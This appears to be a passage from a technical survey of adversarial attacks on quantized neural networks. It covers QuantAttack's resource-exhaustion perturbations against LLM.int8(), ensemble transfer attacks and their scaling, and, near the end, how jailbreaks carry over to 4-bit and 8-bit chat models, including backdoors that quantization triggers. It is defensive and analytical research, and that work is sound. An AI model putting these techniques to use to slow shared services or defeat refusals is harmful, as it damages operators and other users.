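The attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes L_quant + 50·L_cls small. (The update rule printed in the paper adds the sign of the gradient, which would make the loss larger, so this is presumably a misprint.)

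Keeping the label weakens the attack only slightly. Without the second term, the attack raised a ViT's memory use by 18.1%, but only 26% of images kept their label. With a weight of 50 on that term, memory use rose by 17.2% and 90% of images kept their label. With a weight of 500, the figures were 16.3% and 97.8%.

Trying to raise every value in a column, instead of just the top four, cut the extra memory roughly in half, to 9.2%. A single outlier is enough to move a column, so raising the other values doesn't help.

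### Results on single models

Baras and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images to attack ViT and DeiT, two vision transformers of the same size, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the change from clean images when they crafted each perturbation on the same model they attacked.

| | ViT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier columns, clean → attacked | 237 → 3,990 | 1,521 → 8,094 |
| Memory | +17.2% | +29.1% |
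| GPU time | +8.8% | +9.0% |
| Energy | +6.9% | +5.5% |
| Images that kept their label | 90% | 89% |

For ViT, the attacked images have 16.8 times as many outliers, an increase of 1,581%. The paper describes this as "1681% more outliers", but that figure is the ratio written as a percentage.

Even so, most of the model stays in 8 bits. A base-size ViT has 12 blocks of six quantized layers, with about 83,000 input columns in total. If each counted outlier is one column, the attack raised the share of columns in 16 bits from 0.3% to 4.8%. This helps explain how a 17-fold rise in outliers can add only 17% to memory.

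The absolute increases are small too. ViT's memory use rose by 123 megabits, or about 15 megabytes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes. Its processing time rose from 20.1 to 21.9 milliseconds, and DeiT's from 28.1 to 30.6. A camera that takes 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, so neither model would fall behind on this hardware, though they might on a device with less time to spare.

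An operator who cared about speed also probably wouldn't use LLM.int8() on a model this small. Dettmers and colleagues timed it on a layer 768 features wide, the width of these two transformers, and it ran at 0.14 times the speed of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. It became faster than 16-bit arithmetic only at a width of around 5,000. LLM.int8() benefits a small model by reducing its memory use, which is also what QuantAttack worsens most.

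The effect was weaker on four other transformers, which detect objects, caption images or transcribe speech. The attack raised their memory use by 1–3%, even though the inputs did not have to preserve the models' answers. Baras and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned for the classifiers, so tuning the attack for these models might strengthen it.

The universal perturbations, with the budget doubled to 32/255, raised memory use by 2.5% on ViT and 12.4% on DeiT. Without the requirement that the image remain recognizable, memory use rose by 70% and GPU time by 25%.

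The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that the network's maximum energy consumption limits these attacks. For LLM.int8(), the worst case is that every column contains an outlier and the model does all of its multiplication in 16 bits.

### One bad image in a shared batch

Servers often process several images together, and LLM.int8() then stacks their rows into one matrix. Each row has its own scale, so one image cannot make another's rounding coarser. But the choice between 8 and 16 bits applies to a whole column. If one image has an outlier in column 40, LLM.int8() processes that column in 16 bits for every image in the batch.

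Baras and colleagues put one attacked image into batches of different sizes. Memory use rose by 11.7% in a batch of two and by 3.5% in a batch of sixteen. They attribute this to larger batches already containing more natural outliers, spread over more columns, so that the attacked image adds fewer new ones. Dilution probably contributes too, because the 16-bit weights needed for an outlier column take up the same space however many images share them, while the batch's total memory grows.

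The attack therefore also slows down other users whose images are in the same batch. By contrast, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that continuous batching largely protects other users from attacks that make a language model write very long answers. Modern servers use this method, which lets requests join and leave a batch as they start and finish. It may not prevent the column effect, since requests still share a matrix while they run together, but neither group tested LLM.int8() on a language-model server.

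### Transfer from one source model

An attacker without access to the target needs outliers created in one model to also appear in another. They mostly did not carry over between ViT and DeiT. The table shows the change from clean images under direct attacks, transferred attacks and random noise.

| Perturbation | Target | Outliers | Memory | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted on ViT | ViT | +1,581% | +17.2% | +8.8% |
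| Crafted on DeiT | ViT | +10% | +0.2% | −0.02% |
| Random noise | ViT | −1% | −0.1% | −0.8% |
| Crafted on DeiT | DeiT | +432% | +29.1% | +9.0% |
| Crafted on ViT | DeiT | +11% | +1.7% | 0% |
| Random noise | DeiT | +2% | +1.6% | +0.3% |

On DeiT, the transferred attack raised memory use by 1.7%, and unoptimized noise raised it by 1.6%. The transferred inputs created somewhat more outliers than noise did, so a little of the effect seems to transfer, but too little to matter. Even ordinary PGD, run directly on DeiT to cause wrong answers, raised memory use by 6%.

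This failure is striking because the two models are so similar. Both are base-size transformers that cut a 224-by-224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They differ mainly in that ViT was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. PGD inputs, by contrast, usually transferred between the ResNet18 copies that Ravikumar and colleagues trained separately. Perturbations crafted on both transformers together made each use more resources, so inputs that work on both exist, but crafting on one model did not find them.

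### Why outliers may belong to one model

Training two image classifiers on the same labels makes them mostly agree on which pictures show a dog, but not on which internal features are large. Column 40 in ViT has no particular counterpart in DeiT, and DeiT has more than six times as many outliers on clean images. An integrity attack can exploit the task that both models learned, whereas QuantAttack targets internal values of the source model.

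Baras and colleagues traced where their outliers appeared and found a link with layer normalization. This step rescales each row to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies each feature by a learned number γ and adds a learned offset β:

output = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring β, which they found to be very small, a normalized value must exceed 6/γ to become an outlier. With γ = 2 it has to reach 3, and with γ = 0.5 it has to reach 12.

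In a row of 768 values with mean 0 and variance 1, no value can exceed √767, about 27.7, so a feature with γ below about 0.22 cannot become an outlier at this point, whatever the image. Even with γ = 1, a row can hold at most 21 outliers, because the squares of its values sum to 768. To move every column, the attack would have to spread its outliers over at least 37 patches.

The measurements mostly fit this explanation. The attack affected only the last three of the twelve blocks. In each block, three layers compute the attention queries, keys and values directly from a normalized input. The γ for that input was low in every block, and the attack produced no outliers there. The γ for a second normalization, which feeds the block's feedforward network, was below 1 in the first nine blocks and much higher in the last three, where the outliers appeared.

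This account is incomplete. Two other layers in each block receive inputs that are processed further after normalization, and Baras and colleagues suggest that this allows the attack to create outliers there. That does not explain why these layers also had outliers only in the last three blocks. The link to transfer is also an inference. Each model learns its own γ values, so a perturbation tuned to one model's values may target features that the other model scales down, but the paper does not compare the two sets of values.

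The loss function may also contribute to the poor transfer. Once a value exceeds 6, it drops out of L_quant and the attack stops increasing it. The target of 70 strengthens the push on values below 6 but does not require them to get near 70. Many may end up just above 6 in the source model and just below it in another, much as DeepFool inputs stop too close to the source's decision boundary to transfer. Penalizing values until they reach a higher threshold, such as 12, might improve transfer, but Baras and colleagues did not test this.

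### Capping the 16-bit columns

A defender can limit how many columns a layer may process in 16 bits. In the version Baras and colleagues tested, the model finds the outlier columns, keeps a random selection of them in 16 bits up to the limit, and clips the large values in the others to below the threshold. They measured ViT's accuracy on 10,000 clean images.

| Limit per layer | Outliers on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
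|---|---|---|
| 1% | 178 | 79.49% |
| 3% | 380 | 80.62% |
| 5% | 503 | 80.86% |
| 10% | 770 | 80.89% |
| None | 4,000 | 80.89% |

A 5% limit removes seven-eighths of the outliers and lowers accuracy by 0.03 points. A 1% limit leaves an attacked image with fewer outliers than a clean image has without a limit, but it lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. This is a good tradeoff for the defender, at least on this model. The paper does not report memory use or running time with the limit in place, or whether attacked images keep their labels after clipping.

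This is an admission cap in Gu and colleagues' terms, because it limits how much work enters a computationally intensive step. The cap works without detecting attacks, so the attacker has no detector to evade. However, it also restricts legitimate inputs that exceed the limit.

Random selection could be a poor choice for a large language model. Suppose a layer has 4,096 columns, at most 1% of them (40) can stay in 16 bits, and an attacker creates 400 outlier columns. Each natural outlier column then has about a one-in-ten chance of staying in 16 bits. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model Dettmers and colleagues examined, the most common natural outlier typically had a magnitude of about 40, and the cap would usually cut it to 6. The defence would prevent the slowdown but could ruin the answer. Reserving 16-bit places for columns that are large on ordinary text would avoid this.

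The operator can also turn off the 16-bit path by setting the threshold to 0.0. QuantAttack then fails because precision is no longer chosen at run time. According to Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes*, the user guide for the library that implements LLM.int8(), this setting significantly speeds up inference but may lower accuracy. The loss of accuracy depends on the model. In tests by Dettmers and colleagues, removing the 16-bit path raised a 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48.

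### How common LLM.int8() is in 2026

LLM.int8() is still easy to use. A 2026 version of the Hugging Face guide says it can be used with any type of model built from standard linear layers, and the default threshold is still 6. Hugging Face's *Bitsandbytes documentation* lists it as one of the library's three main features.

Recent studies give more attention to methods other than the one QuantAttack targets. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) names GPTQ and AWQ as the two mainstream 4-bit techniques for language models. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) compares six approaches to quantizing models that write code, including GPTQ, AWQ, the Bitsandbytes library and GGUF, a file format for running models locally. GPTQ and AWQ quantize only the weights, before deployment, so an input cannot change the weights' precision. QuantAttack therefore threatens a method that is still widely available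 but that many quantized models do not use. None of these sources counts deployed models.

### Later attacks target the length of the answer

Gu and colleagues discuss attacks on the choices about computation that a model makes at run time, and only one of these, QuantAttack, targets quantization. Much of the later work they describe makes language models write longer answers or overloads the servers that run them. A longer answer takes more computation at any precision, up to the operator's length limit, which is usually far above the length of a normal answer.

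These attacks also transfer better between models. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) alters an image and a text prompt together so that the model keeps writing. On models other than the source, it multiplied energy use by 3.97 and response time by 4.12 on average, about half the gain on the source. QuantAttack inputs made on DeiT and run on ViT achieved 1% of the memory gain of a direct attack on ViT, and the figure in the other direction was 6%. A likely reason is that deciding when to stop writing is part of the task all these models learn, while a feature's internal size is not.

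*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of numerical precision. The attack adds 20 tokens, or word fragments, to a prompt so that a reasoning model begins its answer with doubt and keeps reconsidering. The table shows the average answer length of R1-7b, a small reasoning model, on school mathematics problems, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Precision | Tokens per answer |
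|---|---|
| 16 bits (BF16) | 13,346 ± 1,067 |
| 8 bits (FP8) | 11,650 ± 1,277 |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 9,599 ± 1,491 |

The 8-bit model produced 87% as much text as the 16-bit one, a difference that could be due to chance, and the 4-bit model produced 72% as much. Miao and colleagues present this as a test of the attack's robustness, which suggests that they reused the 16-bit prefixes, but they do not say so plainly. If they reused the prefixes, the attack transfers well from 16 bits to 4, but if they crafted new ones for each precision, the table compares three direct attacks.

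The researchers also tried their prefixes on two online services. Prefixes crafted on gpt-oss-20b made OpenAI's o3 give answers about 1.9 to 2.7 times as long. Those crafted on R1-7b lengthened DeepSeek-R1's answers by 24% on one set of problems and 42% on another. They do not report the precision of either service, so these figures measure transfer between models but don't show whether quantization affects it.

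## Attacks crafted on several source models at once

An ensemble attack uses several source models to craft one adversarial input. Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) as a way to fool a model the attacker cannot see. They reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another.

The success of such an attack depends heavily on whether the target was one of the source models. If it was, the attack only has to find a perturbation that harms all the source models, as the joint attacks on voting defences did, but if the target was held out, the perturbation also has to transfer to it. An attacker should therefore expect the results for held-out targets unless they have a list of candidate models that includes the target.

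### Ways of combining the sources

Attackers commonly use one of these methods:

- **Averaging probabilities.** The attacker averages the probabilities that the members give to each class and attacks the average. Liu and colleagues used this method in 2016.
- **Averaging logits.** The attacker averages the raw class scores before converting them to probabilities. Dong and colleagues proposed this along with their momentum method.
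- **Picking one model at random.** At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on a single member, chosen at random.

The methods differ in which members they push hardest. Suppose there are two classes. Member A scores the correct class 4 logits above the wrong one, so it gives the correct class a probability p of 0.982. Member B scores the correct class 1 logit below the wrong one, so its p is 0.269. A small cut in the correct class's lead lowers p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.018 for A and 0.197 for B. An attack on the average probability therefore gains 11 times as much from the same cut in B, even though B is already fooled. Some attacks average the members' cross-entropy losses instead, which changes the slope to 1 − p and raises the ratio to 41.

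Averaging logits gives A and B equal weight, but it can hide the attack's failure on one of them. If the attack pushes B's lead to −5 and leaves A's at 4, the average is −0.5, so the combined model is wrong although A is still right. Picking one model at random for each step avoids both this problem and unequal weighting when the attack uses only the gradient's signs, since every step then has the same size. It also needs only one gradient per step instead of one per model. However, a step on B can undo progress on A.

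### What an unseen target must share

A simple model shows why more sources could help. Suppose each network's gradient has a part of length s that all the networks share, and a private part of length r that is perpendicular to everything else. Averaging K sources keeps the shared part but shrinks the private part to r/√K. The cosine between the average and the gradient of a held-out network of the same kind is

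cos = s² / ( √(s² + r²/K) · √(s² + r²) ).

With r = 3s, the cosine is 0.10 for one source, 0.18 for four, 0.25 for 16 and 0.30 for 64, and it never exceeds 0.32. The damage from a transferred perturbation is, to first order, proportional to this cosine, so the first few added sources help most. If the target lacks the shared part, the cosine is zero no matter how many sources the attacker uses.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that gradients have this form. Their main theorem treats the sources and the target as draws from one distribution of models, though an appendix discusses targets from a different distribution. They bound how much less transferable the crafted input is than the most transferable input within the budget. For the fully connected networks they analyse, the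 bound shrinks with the square root of the number of sources. It is looser when the sources depend on one another.

They also argue that attackers should choose sources that disagree. Their argument rests on an identity for the squared error, averaged over models:

average of (f − y)² = (average f − y)² + variance of f,

where f is a model's prediction and y is the correct answer. For a given average prediction, more disagreement means a higher average error. It does not mean that the attack fools more models. Let y = 1, and let a negative prediction count as wrong. If two models both predict −0.2, the average error is 1.44 and both are wrong. If they predict 0.6 and −1.0, the average error rises to 2.08, but only one is wrong.

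Yao and colleagues crafted inputs on up to 18 small networks and tested them on a separately trained ResNet-18. The attacks succeeded more often as they added source networks, but disagreement among the sources mattered little. On CIFAR10, the variance term was about a hundredth the size of the other term, and it sometimes fell while the success rate rose.

### The leave-one-out test

Liu and colleagues (2016) took five ImageNet classifiers, crafted inputs on each set of four and tested them on the fifth. They used 100 images that all five classified correctly. For each target, the table compares the four-source attack with the best of the four single sources. For untargeted attacks it gives the target's accuracy in percent, where lower is better for the attacker. For targeted attacks it gives the percentage of images that received the attacker's chosen label, where higher is better.

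| Held-out target | Untargeted, best single source | Untargeted, four sources | Targeted, best single source | Targeted, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 19 | 0 | 4 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

The targeted results are more impressive, because inputs crafted on a single model almost never produced the chosen label on another model. The ensemble images were more distorted, with a root-mean-square change of about 31 on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with 23 for single-model images. But distorting the single-model images more did not improve their transfer, so the extra distortion does not explain the gain.

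In the untargeted test, the ensemble needed less distortion, about 17 compared with 23, but against GoogLeNet it did no better than an attack crafted on VGG-16 alone. (The paper states that single-source attacks always left at least 12% accuracy, but its table gives 5% for this pair.) Even 17 is large by later standards, because a perturbation within the common L∞ limit of 16/255 has a root-mean-square change of at most 16.

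The test was also weaker for the ResNets than for the other targets, because the ensemble used against each ResNet contained two other ResNets. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relative among the sources. The targeted attack succeeded 38–46% of the time on the ResNets, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet.

The source models used to craft the attacks were much easier to fool than held-out targets, giving the chosen label to 63–99% of the targeted images. A study that tested only the source models would have missed most of the difficulty of fooling held-out ones.

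One-step targeted attacks gained nothing from the ensemble. Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more convincing one for targeted attacks is that a single direction through image space passes through few of the thousand classes and usually misses the chosen one. The other, which they suggest for one-step attacks, is that the members' gradients are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their average is almost perpendicular to each of them. That conclusion does not follow, because the average of four perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each.

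They also submitted targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models and training data they did not know. By their own subjective count, Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 76% of the images made on the ensemble and 57% of those made on VGG-16 alone. It returned a label close to the chosen one for 18% of the ensemble images and 2% of the VGG-16 images.

### Slowing down two transformers together

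In QuantAttack, inputs crafted on ViT barely slowed DeiT, and vice versa. Baras and colleagues therefore crafted inputs on both models, picking one at random for each step. Their experiments on memory and running time tested these inputs only on the same two models. The table shows the increase over clean images.

| Target | Memory, joint attack | Memory, direct attack | GPU time, joint attack | GPU time, direct attack |
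|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 13.7% | 17.2% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| DeiT | 21.3% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 9.0% |

The joint attack kept 73–83% of the direct attack's effect. Some of the reduction may come from the random choice, which gives each model only about half of the steps.

Baras and colleagues present this as a way to improve transferability, but they did not test the joint inputs on a third model. The result helps an attacker who knows that the device runs either ViT or DeiT. For a device that runs another transformer, the only evidence is that inputs crafted on a single model failed to transfer. Adding source models may not help much in that case if each model has its own set of features that the attack can enlarge.

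### Holding out a quantizer

In a separate experiment, Baras and colleagues held out a quantizer while keeping the ViT the same. The quantizers were PTQ4ViT and RepQ-ViT, which are static post-training methods designed for vision transformers, and LLM.int8(), which is dynamic. They again designed the attack to create outliers, but they measured accuracy, counting the model's answer on the clean image as correct.

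The table gives accuracy in percent. Bold figures are for quantizers that were not used to craft the input. The results show which two quantizers make up each pair, because their accuracy falls to 28% or below while the third quantizer's stays at 54% or above. The last row is for random noise.

| Crafted on | PTQ4ViT | RepQ-ViT | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTQ4ViT | 10 | **62** | **82** |
| RepQ-ViT | **56** | 10 | **81** |
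| LLM.int8() | **84** | **87** | 26 |
| PTQ4ViT and LLM.int8() | 22 | **69** | 28 |
| RepQ-ViT and LLM.int8() | **54** | 10 | 26 |
| PTQ4ViT and RepQ-ViT | 22 | 10 | **81** |
| All three | 25 | 10 | 26 |
| Random noise | 68 | 62 | 48 |

Attacks crafted on an ensemble worked almost as well against its member models as direct attacks did. The only clear exception was PTQ4ViT, whose accuracy was 10% under direct attack and 22–25% under the ensemble attacks. An attacker who knows that the device uses one of these three quantizers can therefore attack it almost as effectively without knowing which one.

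Adding a second source model did not help against a held-out quantizer. On PTQ4ViT, the two-source attack left accuracy at 54%, compared with 56% for the best single source. That two-point gap is well within chance if this experiment used 500 images, like the paper's other attacks on individual images. On LLM.int8(), accuracy was 81% with either attack. On RepQ-ViT, the two-source attack did worse, leaving accuracy at 69% instead of 62%.

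Baras and colleagues conclude that inputs made on one static quantizer transfer effectively to the other, but their noise results weaken that claim. They tested noise in a separate experiment with a budget of 16/255, and they do not state the budget for the transfer tests. The settings probably match, because the direct attacks on ViT gave 10%, 10% and 26% in both experiments. If they do, transferred inputs beat noise only on PTQ4ViT, and the best of them did exactly as well as noise on RepQ-ViT.

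On LLM.int8(), noise did far more damage than any transferred input, which is odd. This quantizer barely changes the model (ViT's accuracy on clean images was 80.5% with it and 80.6% without), so there is no obvious reason why noise should hurt it more than it hurts the two static versions. The 48% may therefore be a poor baseline, but the comparison between one source and two does not depend on it.

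The poor transfer may come from the attack's objective. All three targets are versions of one trained network, and Costa and Pinto found that strong attacks on the classification error transfer almost fully from a trained network to its 8-bit version. QuantAttack instead raises internal values, which static quantizers and LLM.int8() handle differently. An ordinary PGD attack on the same three versions would probably transfer better, with or without an ensemble.

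### One mixed-precision source or several sources

The quantization aware attack (QAA) uses a single network that switches between rounded and unrounded activations. An attacker could get a similar mixture without fine-tuning by combining a 32-bit and a 2-bit network. Yang, Lin and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with ResNet-34 on ImageNet: averaging the logits, averaging the probabilities, and picking one of the two networks at random. QAA beat all three on every target except ResNet-50, where averaging the logits did slightly better.

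They add that ensembles multiply the amount of computation. This is true of averaging, which needs a gradient from each network at every step. Random selection needs only one gradient per step, the same as QAA, and its only extra requirement is storage for a second network. QAA's advantage over random selection is therefore mainly its higher success rate. The ensemble was also weak, because it had only two networks and they shared an architecture.

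LGV is a stronger competitor to QAA. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a full-precision ResNet-34 for ten more passes through the data and saved 40 snapshots, which the attack sampled at random without repeats. QAA needed one pass and one stored network. The table gives average success rates in percent against held-out, full-precision targets. All the attacks used CIM.

| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
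|---|---|---|
| QAA | 93.5 | 82.6 |
| LGV | 94.0 | 82.4 |
| LGV and QAA | 95.4 | 87.1 |

QAA matches LGV with a tenth of the training and a fortieth of the storage, though the storage figure may overstate the difference. If the attack uses one of LGV's 40 snapshots per step and takes ten steps, as in the paper's other experiments, it uses only ten snapshots per image, so an attacker could probably store fewer than 40.

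The combination used the QAA network for about half of the steps. On adversarially trained targets, it gained 4.7 points over LGV alone, which already used 40 snapshots. A single low-precision source thus seems to add something that more full-precision snapshots of the same network do not. QAA did better than LGV on the three Inception-type targets but worse on the ResNets and VGG networks.

### How transfer grows with the number of sources

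Most attacks have used fewer than five source models, because each one adds a gradient computation to every step. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, separate the number of models used per step from the number used over the whole attack. Their selective ensemble attack draws a new random subset of the source models at each step and averages their logits.

The sources were 20 ImageNet classifiers. The eight held-out targets were two convolutional networks, two transformers and four defended models. The attack took ten steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows average success with the momentum method.

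| Sources | Gradients per step | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 4 | 72.6 |
| A random 2 of 20, without repeats | 2 | 85.5 |
| A random 4 of 20 | 4 | 88.4 |
| All 20 at every step | 20 | 93.2 |

Drawing two new source models at each step worked better than using four fixed ones and took half the computation. When four are drawn at random at each step, the attack uses about 18 of the 20 networks over its ten steps, since each network has a 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% chance of never being drawn. The gain was largest on the transformers. Success on ViT rose from 55% with four fixed sources to 77% with four random ones.

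Other results from Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety over the whole attack matters more than the number of sources in each step. On the four defended targets, the success rate was 30.8% with three fixed sources, 35.1% with three drawn at random from four at each step, and 35.2% with all four at every step. On the eight targets, the best of four more elaborate methods for combining a fixed set of four sources reached 80.4%, compared with 88.4% for random selection from 20.

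Extra source models help less when the base attack is better. Across eight base attacks, drawing four source models from a pool of 20 beat using four fixed ones by an average of 8.5 points. The gain was 15.8 points with the plain momentum method but only 3.0 with PGN, which searches for flat regions of the error surface.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 sources. They ran targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 on 100 images and tested seven held-out classifiers, including Swin transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. The success rate roughly followed

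success = α·log T + C,

where T is the number of sources, and α and C depend on the target and the chosen label. Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of points, α·log 2. Going from 32 sources to 64 helps as much as going from one to two, but it takes 31 more networks. The paper describes the success rate as "converging exponentially", which gives the wrong impression, because under this law each extra source adds less than the one before. The law must also fail before success reaches 100%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues likewise saw slower gains beyond about 20 sources.

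The logarithmic law is an observation about the models that Liu and colleagues (2024) tested. The accompanying theory assumes that the source and target models are drawn independently from one distribution. Liu and colleagues concede that their models do not meet this assumption, because all were trained on ImageNet, and they treat the theorems only as a sign that the attack should converge.

The choice of optimizer matters more as the ensemble grows. When Liu and colleagues used the ordinary momentum method, the average gradient shrank towards zero as they added sources, an effect they call gradient conflict. The shrinkage alone would not stop this attack, which normalizes the gradient and then uses only its signs. It is a more serious problem that the average becomes less aligned with each member's gradient. For 64 perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine between the average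 and each gradient is only 1/8. The momentum method's success still rose with more sources, but more slowly than that of methods designed to find weaknesses common to all the members.

The same paper attacked commercial models with images crafted on 12 versions of CLIP, a type of network that matches images with text. With a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned the attacker's chosen object for 99% of images when the object was a cat but 52% when it was a car. The abstract gives a success rate above 90%, but the average over the five objects was 86%.

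### How much diversity adds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also compared four sources from one family with one source from each of four families. A mixed ensemble had the highest average success, 78.5%, against 65.6–76.5% for the single families. However, two of the eight targets in this test were VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which were themselves members of the VGG and DenseNet ensembles. Leaving out those two targets gives a cleaner comparison:

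| Four sources | Average success on the other six targets (%) |
|---|---|
| VGG | 55.2 |
| ResNet | 65.6 |
| DPN | 67.4 |
| DenseNet | 69.9 |
| One from each family | 71.9 |

The mixed ensemble beats the average family by about 7 points but the best family by only 2. The choice of family matters more, since VGG and DenseNet differ by nearly 15 points. Mixing is a sensible precaution because an attacker seldom knows which family will transfer best.

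*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) selects sources by measuring their diversity directly. It starts with the two object detectors whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity, then repeatedly adds the detector least similar to those already chosen. This rule could mislead an attacker choosing among precisions, because Bernhard and colleagues found cosines close to zero between versions of one architecture at different bitwidths. The rule might rate those versions as highly diverse although they share a design and training data. Low cosines also do not separate good ensembles from bad ones very clearly. In the comparison of three sources with four, Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.0062 and 0.0055 between members, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular in both ensembles.

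*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, found that ensembles consistently did well against convolutional networks but varied more against transformers. Self-ensembles, which create several sources by modifying a single network, mostly did worse than other ensembles, which the paper attributes largely to their limited diversity. Quantized copies of one network are similar, so copies at many bitwidths are probably a poor substitute for several architectures.

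### Whether the gains extend to quantized targets

No study that measured how transfer grows with the number of source models lists a quantized network among its targets. Liu and colleagues (2024) came closest by attacking bit depth reduction, a defence that rounds the image to fewer levels before passing it to an ordinary network. More sources helped there too, but the defence rounds only the input, not the network's activations. The commercial models in the study may well run at reduced precision, but the study does not report whether they do.

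Most research on quantized targets has crafted attacks on one source model at a time. The patches in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, for example, came from a single 32-bit model. The main exception is the QuantAttack table, which holds out a quantizer but keeps the network fixed. An attacker without access to the target usually knows neither its quantizer nor its network.

Using several source models probably improves transfer to 8-bit targets too. Given the results of Costa and Pinto and of *Breaking TinyML*, if an input crafted on several models fools a full-precision network, it should usually fool the 8-bit version as well.

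Attacks crafted on full-precision sources transfer less well to networks retrained at 2 to 4 bits, which makes results on those networks harder to predict. Adding a 2-bit source to an ensemble of different architectures would be a natural remedy. Combining LGV with QAA comes closest to this, but the ensemble contained only ResNet-34 networks, and all the reported targets ran at full precision.

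## Language models at full and reduced precision

Developers of open language models usually publish the weights at 16 bits, and other people make 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Kaya notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) that phones and laptops usually run 4-bit copies, which a third party can often make with a single command. People usually check that such a copy is still capable, but assume without checking that it still refuses the same requests.

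An attacker can raise a pixel's value by a hundredth, but can change a prompt only by adding, removing or swapping whole tokens, and none of these changes is small enough to disappear when the model rounds its input. A chat model also writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it, so a rounding error that changes one early token can change the rest of the reply. Researchers measure the harm as changed answers or as lost refusals, where a model carries out a request it should have declined. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to cause a lost refusal.

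### Transfer, divergence and backdoors

Reports that quantization makes a language model unsafe can refer to three different things:

- **Transfer:** an input works on both the original and the quantized copy.
- **Divergence:** an input works on the quantized copy but fails on the original.
- **A backdoor:** someone tampers with the weights before publishing them, so that quantization triggers bad behaviour. This attack requires control of the published model, while the other two require only a suitable input.

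### How many inputs carry over

Kaya compared three chat models of 3–4 billion parameters with their quantized copies. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B received 400 ready-made jailbreak prompts. In another, Qwen2.5-3B received 562 harmful requests, with the opening words of a compliant reply already filled in. A separate language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The counts below follow from the rates and disagreements that Kaya reports.

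| Request succeeded on | Llama, 4-bit copy | Qwen, 4-bit copy | Qwen, 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original and copy | 126 | 68 | 76 |
| Original only | 54 | 33 | 25 |
| Copy only | 13 | 68 | 29 |

Of the prompts that worked on the original Llama, 70% also worked on its 4-bit copy. For Qwen, the share was 67% at 4 bits and 75% at 8 bits, so most of Qwen's loss already appears at 8 bits, where rounding barely changes the model. Kaya explains that many replies in the second test were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance could change the result in either direction. The 8-bit copies of the three models changed the verdict on 3–10% of requests, but overall success rates did not change significantly.

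For the 4-bit Qwen, however, twice as many requests succeeded only on the copy as only on the original. An auditor who collected every request that worked on the original would have missed half of those that worked on the copy.

The judge missed many harmful replies, especially ones cut off at the length limit. The increase in Qwen's harmful replies was 6 percentage points according to the judge, but 19 (95% interval 6 to 33) according to labels by Kaya, the only human annotator.

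### Why copies of the same model differ

Quantizers that produce 4-bit copies differ in their effect on refusals. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful replies in Kaya's two tests. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format, and Q4_K_M is a common GGUF format.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
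| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

For the last row, Kaya altered the original weights by as much as the default 4-bit rounding does, but in a shuffled or random pattern. The average effect of these changes was close to zero, while reversing the sign of the real rounding error reversed the estimated effect in both models. The direction of the shift therefore depends on the particular rounding error and cannot be predicted from the number of bits. A standard quality check may not reveal the shift. With half the real rounding error, Llama predicted text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points.

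The default 4-bit Llama did not become better at recognizing harm. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

Other studies of Llama-3.2-3B found different effects. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that an AWQ copy refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) found that the untampered model's jailbreak rate stayed between 2.7% and 4.8% at every precision from 32 bits to 4. The studies used different prompts, software and ways of counting refusals, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a result for one 4-bit copy does not reliably predict the result for another.

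### Benchmark studies of quantized models

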